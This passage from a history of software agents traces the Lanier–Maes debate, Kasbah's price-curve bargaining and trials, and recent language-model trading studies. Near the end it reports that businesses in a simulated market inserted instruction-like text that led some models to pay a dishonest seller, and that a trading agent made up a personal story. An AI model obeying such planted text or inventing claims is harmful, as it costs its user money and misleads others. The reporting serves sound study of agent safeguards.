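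Lanier considered the obvious remedy of letting users see and edit the agent's picture of them. He wrote that this would satisfy him completely, but that the program would no longer be an agent because its user would have taken charge of it. By that definition, Maes's mail agent was barely an agent either, since its user could set its thresholds, question its predictions and teach it with made-up examples, so their disagreement was partly about what "agent" means. His claim that people limit themselves to suit the software is empirical, but his evidence was mostly his own observation of people using products such as Apple's Newton, a handheld computer.

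In the January 1997 debate, Maes agreed that agents make users dumb to some extent. If she doesn't fix her own car, she said, she won't learn about fixing cars. She saw no problem with that as long as she could always call someone who did know, because she would rather learn about other things. This is a reasonable answer about lost skills, but it doesn't address Lanier's complaint that people would come to have simpler tastes and simpler ideas of themselves.

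Almost three decades later, Maes helped run an experiment on what people lose when they hand over mental work. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wrote short essays in three sessions while electrodes on their heads recorded brain activity. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no tools. Connections between brain regions were weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

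In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched methods. Those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their brain connectivity did not rise to the level of people who had worked without tools from the start. This result bears most directly on Maes's 1997 answer, because it suggests that the effects might last after the tool is gone, but it is also the least well supported. The neuroscientist Adam Green pointed out in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025) that the group was very small and the participants were returning to topics they had already written about, which may call on different mental resources. Kosmyna herself said that the study could not show whether habitual use changes how people think.

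Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study of this design needed about 159 participants. They also found that the paper reported one fourth-session result in opposite directions in two places. They questioned its central idea that handing over more work builds up a "cognitive debt", because people who used a search engine handed over part of the work but could quote their essays as well as people with no tools. Weaker connectivity could also reflect differences in attention, strategy or motivation rather than less thinking.

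The experiment therefore does not show that ChatGPT users lost the ability to write. Its clearest finding, that people remember less of an essay they did not fully compose, resembles Maes's remark about her car. But students write essays to learn, and having a chatbot always available does not replace that learning. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' use of AI, raises the possibility that people who hand over their thinking get worse at it and so hand over more. It also found that students did not automatically use AI more responsibly as they gained experience with it.

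If that is right, it is also a problem for gradual trust, because Maes counted on experience to teach people when to rely on an agent. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts, but a student who has had little practice building arguments may be unable to tell whether the chatbot has produced a good one.

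## Agents that buy and sell

Someone who sends an agent shopping can see what it paid, but may not be able to tell whether a better agent would have paid less. The agent's mistakes also cost its user money, and the other party to the deal gains from them. Maes said in 1997 that a wrongly recommended Web page did little harm, but by then her group had already tested agents that could commit their users to a sale.

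Maes and her student Anthony Chavez built Kasbah, an online marketplace where agents bought and sold second-hand goods for their users. In their first paper on it, *Kasbah*, they compare a selling agent to a classified advertisement that goes out and looks for buyers. Firefly could pool its users' tastes because everyone gained, but in Kasbah every dollar an agent saved its user was a dollar less for the seller.

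Kasbah's agents also learned nothing. Their users gave them explicit instructions, much as in the rule-based systems that Maes and Kozierok had criticized. In a 1997 thesis, also called *Kasbah*, Chavez explained that selling something is a specific, one-time job. An agent can watch its user file hundreds of messages, but most people sell a particular CD only once, so there is no habit to learn. The instructions were short because the agent had a built-in method of bargaining.

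### How the agents bargained

The user described the item, set a desired price, a limit price and a deadline, and chose one of three strategies. The limit was the lowest price a seller would accept or the highest a buyer would pay. The marketplace then connected the agent with others trading the same thing.

A selling agent started at the desired price and came down to the limit by the deadline. Let *D* be the desired price, *L* the lowest acceptable price, *T* the total time available and *t* the time that has passed. Chavez gives the asking price as:

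asking price = D − (t/T)^N × (D − L)

*N* is 1 for the "anxious" strategy, 2 for "cool-headed" and 3 for "greedy". Suppose someone offers a CD at $12 and will accept as little as $9. Halfway to the deadline, the anxious agent asks $10.50, the cool-headed one $11.25 and the greedy one about $11.63. All three reach $9 at the deadline, so the greedy agent holds out longest and then drops its price fastest. Kasbah's buying agents raised their offers along the same curves, but their slowest strategy was called "frugal" instead of "greedy".

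The formula does not depend on what other agents are doing. If ten more people put the same CD on sale, the price stays on its curve unless the user changes the settings, which the user could do at any time.

An agent could send another agent only two kinds of message. It could ask for the other agent's current price or make an offer, which the other agent accepted or rejected. In the version the group tested in public, an accepted offer bound both sides.

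Chavez and Maes published the record of one negotiation, over an ace of spades. The seller wanted 100 but would take 50, while the keener of two buyers started at 70 and would go up to 110. After about a minute and a half, the seller's agent offered the card at 79 and the buyer's agent accepted. Nineteen seconds earlier, the buyer's agent had offered 81, but the seller's agent was then still holding out for 83. By the time of the sale, the buyer's agent was willing to offer about 83, so the seller could have got about four more.

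In a later version, an agent asked for the other agent's current price before making an offer. Agents always revealed their true current price, so the one making the offer could take the whole difference between the two prices. With the seller at 79 and the buyer at 83, the card would sell for 83 if the seller's agent had its turn first and for 79 if the buyer's agent did.

### Six hours of trading

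On October 30, 1996, the group tried Kasbah on guests from industry at a Media Lab symposium. In *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues give the number of participants as about 200 in one place and 171 in another. Many were not technical, and none had come across Kasbah before.

Each guest received three objects and 50 "bits" of play money. The nine kinds of goods included mugs, watches, cameras and three different books. At the end of the day a bottle of wine cost 70 bits, so guests who wanted one had to sell something. They created their agents at 20 kiosks, in sessions of about five minutes, and every agent had a deadline of 5 p.m. When an agent made a deal, its owner got a pager message with the price and the other person's name. The two owners then went to a transaction center to make the exchange.

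The guests created 625 agents, and 510 of them made deals. Each sale takes two agents, so there were about 255 sales. The 82 percent success rate is inflated, however, because the organizers added their own agents shortly before closing to get rid of the remaining goods.

The strategies worked only partly as expected. Anxious agents paid more than frugal ones for almost every kind of good, averaging about 45 for mugs compared with 25. Anxious agents were also expected to find a deal more often. For mugs they did, 90 percent of the time compared with 65 percent for frugal agents, but for most other goods the frugal agents found deals most often. Chavez and colleagues thought this might be because people kept changing their agents' prices themselves. Users also chose their own strategies and limits, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the curve.

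At one point somebody spread a rumor that every guest would get a free watch at the end of the day. The price of watches collapsed, then recovered when people learned that the rumor was false. The agents could not hear the rumor, but their owners did and rushed to the kiosks to change the agents' prices.

The limit price capped each purchase but not a person's total spending. Someone with 50 bits could create three buying agents with limits of 40 bits each and end up owing 120. Several guests did buy more than they could pay for. Some had misunderstood how their agents bargained, some had counted on sales that came too late, and others had assumed they could get credit. Chavez and colleagues suggested giving all of a person's agents a shared budget, or linking them so that the others would stop when one bought something.

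Guests enjoyed the day, and some skipped talks to watch their agents closely. Guests changed or deleted agents an average of 6.5 times. This is good evidence that people could understand and use the system, but it hardly shows that the agents saved them work.

### Did people want smarter agents?

The group had simplified the agents before the symposium because early tests suggested that people might be uncomfortable letting a complex, hard-to-predict agent spend their money. Chavez and colleagues concluded that users' acceptance may limit how sophisticated trading agents can be more than AI technology does. They wrote that people will widely accept such agents only if what the agents do is easy to understand and control.

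This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In the early test that Chavez describes, about ten students and one faculty member from the Media Lab used agents to trade playing cards and build poker hands. Chavez and Maes at first concluded from the results that agents needed to be "smarter" and reason more like people. Many users even wanted the agent to work out the desired price. Chavez and Maes pointed out that people tell a real-estate agent that their house is taking too long to sell, rather than asking the agent to switch from a cubic price curve to a linear one.

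In the thesis, Chavez drew a different lesson from what appears to be the same test. Many participants were disappointed that the agents were so simple, but when Chavez asked what would improve them, most wanted more information to choose better settings themselves. People may well want both a cleverer agent and one they can understand. The group did not report having people trade with both a simple agent and a complex one, which it would have needed to do to find out which matters more to them.

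### Real money at MIT

On February 3, 1998, the group opened a version of Kasbah to the whole university, letting people sell their own books and music for real money. Smith (1998) reports in *Kasbah@MIT* that 719 people joined and created many agents. But they made so few sales that Smith called the results "quantitatively inconclusive".

Agents now had to get their owners' permission before closing a deal. This protected buyers from wrong purchases, since the program matched titles by spelling and might confuse a book on physics with one on psychics. But the deal could be gone by the time the owner answered. Buyers and sellers also rated each other after a sale, and users could tell their agents to avoid anyone whose average rating was too low. A person could still escape a bad rating by opening a new account.

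Smith explained the few sales by saying that a marketplace needs a lot of items that a lot of people want. At the symposium, everyone traded the same nine kinds of goods, but at the university, someone selling a particular album had to wait for a buyer who wanted it. Kasbah automated the search and the bargaining, but neither helps much when there is nobody to bargain with. Smith was encouraged that no one complained about their agents' failure to sell, though some users may have forgotten that their items were for sale.

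### Bargaining over more than price

Smith also criticized programs that compare sellers by price alone. BargainFinder, from Andersen Consulting, looked for the cheapest copy of a CD, and some shops blocked it because they did not want customers to judge them only on price. The cheapest shop might deliver late or charge for returns.

Maes's group was already working on Tete-a-Tete, a system in which agents would negotiate over other terms as well. Moukas, Zacharia and colleagues (2000) call this integrative negotiation in their overview, *Agent-Mediated Electronic Commerce*. It can leave both sides better off. For example, a shopper in no hurry might accept slower delivery in return for a longer warranty, which may suit the shop too.

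But to bargain in this way, an agent needs a measure of how much a week's delay or an extra year of warranty is worth to its user, which is much harder to enter on a form than a limit price. In a survey with almost the same title, Guttman, Moukas and Maes write that agents suit commerce better when preferences are easy to express and a less than ideal deal carries little risk. By that standard, bargaining over more terms is less suitable for an agent, even though it is more useful.

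Maes's next company, Frictionless Commerce, took a more cautious approach. According to *Pattie Maes and Her Agents Provocateurs* in strategy+business, its software compared products by price, options, delivery time and warranty, and showed them to the shopper side by side. This resembles Shneiderman's displays more than an agent that completes the transaction.

### Language models as traders

Language-model agents can read an ordinary description of an item and bargain over anything people can put into words. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let such agents trade their belongings. Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, the office messaging system. Each had $100 to spend, and none checked with its owner before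 agreeing to a deal.

Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The stronger model got better prices. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

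The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They chose after seeing the results of all four runs, which an ordinary shopper could not do.

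The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the study doesn't show how agents would fare against a company trying to exploit them. Anthropic also sells both models and benefits if customers think the stronger one is worth paying for. Still, it assigned the models at random and compared prices for the same items, so the study is better evidence about bargaining than Kasbah's comparison of strategies.

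Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested agents against sellers who cheated. Their market, built at Microsoft, was entirely simulated, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as tacos and outdoor seating. The researchers measured how well the customer did as:

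utility = V × F − P

*V* is the value of getting everything the customer asked for, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it did not, and *P* is the price. If a meal costs $20 on average, *V* is 40, so paying $18 for a meal that meets every requirement gives a utility of 22. Paying $18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer asked for gives −18.

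When the agents were given the three best-matching businesses to choose from, two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more businesses. As the list grew from three businesses to 100, the customers' total utility fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

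One likely reason is that all the models tended to take the first offer they received, choosing it between 60 and 100 percent of the time and rarely choosing the third. This does no harm if the offers are equally good, but it rewards businesses for answering quickly instead of offering better value. Kasbah's first agents had a similar fault. They accepted any offer that met their price, even if a better one was available, until users complained and Chavez changed them.

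Some businesses in the simulation put fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about competitors in their descriptions. Others inserted text that looked like instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but the inserted instructions often made GPT-4o and two smaller models send every payment to the dishonest business. These are models from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

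### Which safeguards survived

A Kasbah agent could not sell a CD below its $9 minimum, because the formula never produced a lower price. Project Deal's participants also named minimum prices, and Bansal and colleagues gave each customer's agent the average cost of what the customer wanted. But these figures were only information for a language model to consider, and neither report describes a separate program that would have blocked a worse deal.

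The new agents are also much less predictable. A Kasbah user could work out in advance what the agent would ask at any hour. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog made up a story about having just moved into a new home. Magentic Marketplace kept more of Kasbah's structure. Businesses had to make formal proposals that listed items and prices, and customers' agents accepted a particular proposal by paying. But the agents could also exchange free text and read the businesses' descriptions, and the dishonest businesses used this text to insert instructions. Kasbah's agents were immune to this kind of persuasion because they could discuss only prices.

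Kasbah's university version checked with the owner before every deal, a step that Project Deal dropped. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, a mistake he could easily have caught if the agent had checked with him. Anthropic said it does not think real agents should work without such checks. Bansal and colleagues also favored keeping people in control of important purchases. However, people who have to approve many requests soon stop reading them.

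It would be easy to give a language-model agent a hard limit again. The model could bargain while an ordinary program refused any payment above a set price or, unlike in Kasbah, above a total budget. That would prevent the worst mistakes, but it would not have helped the owner of the folding bicycle. If the owner had set a floor of $30, the program would have allowed a sale at either $38 or $65.
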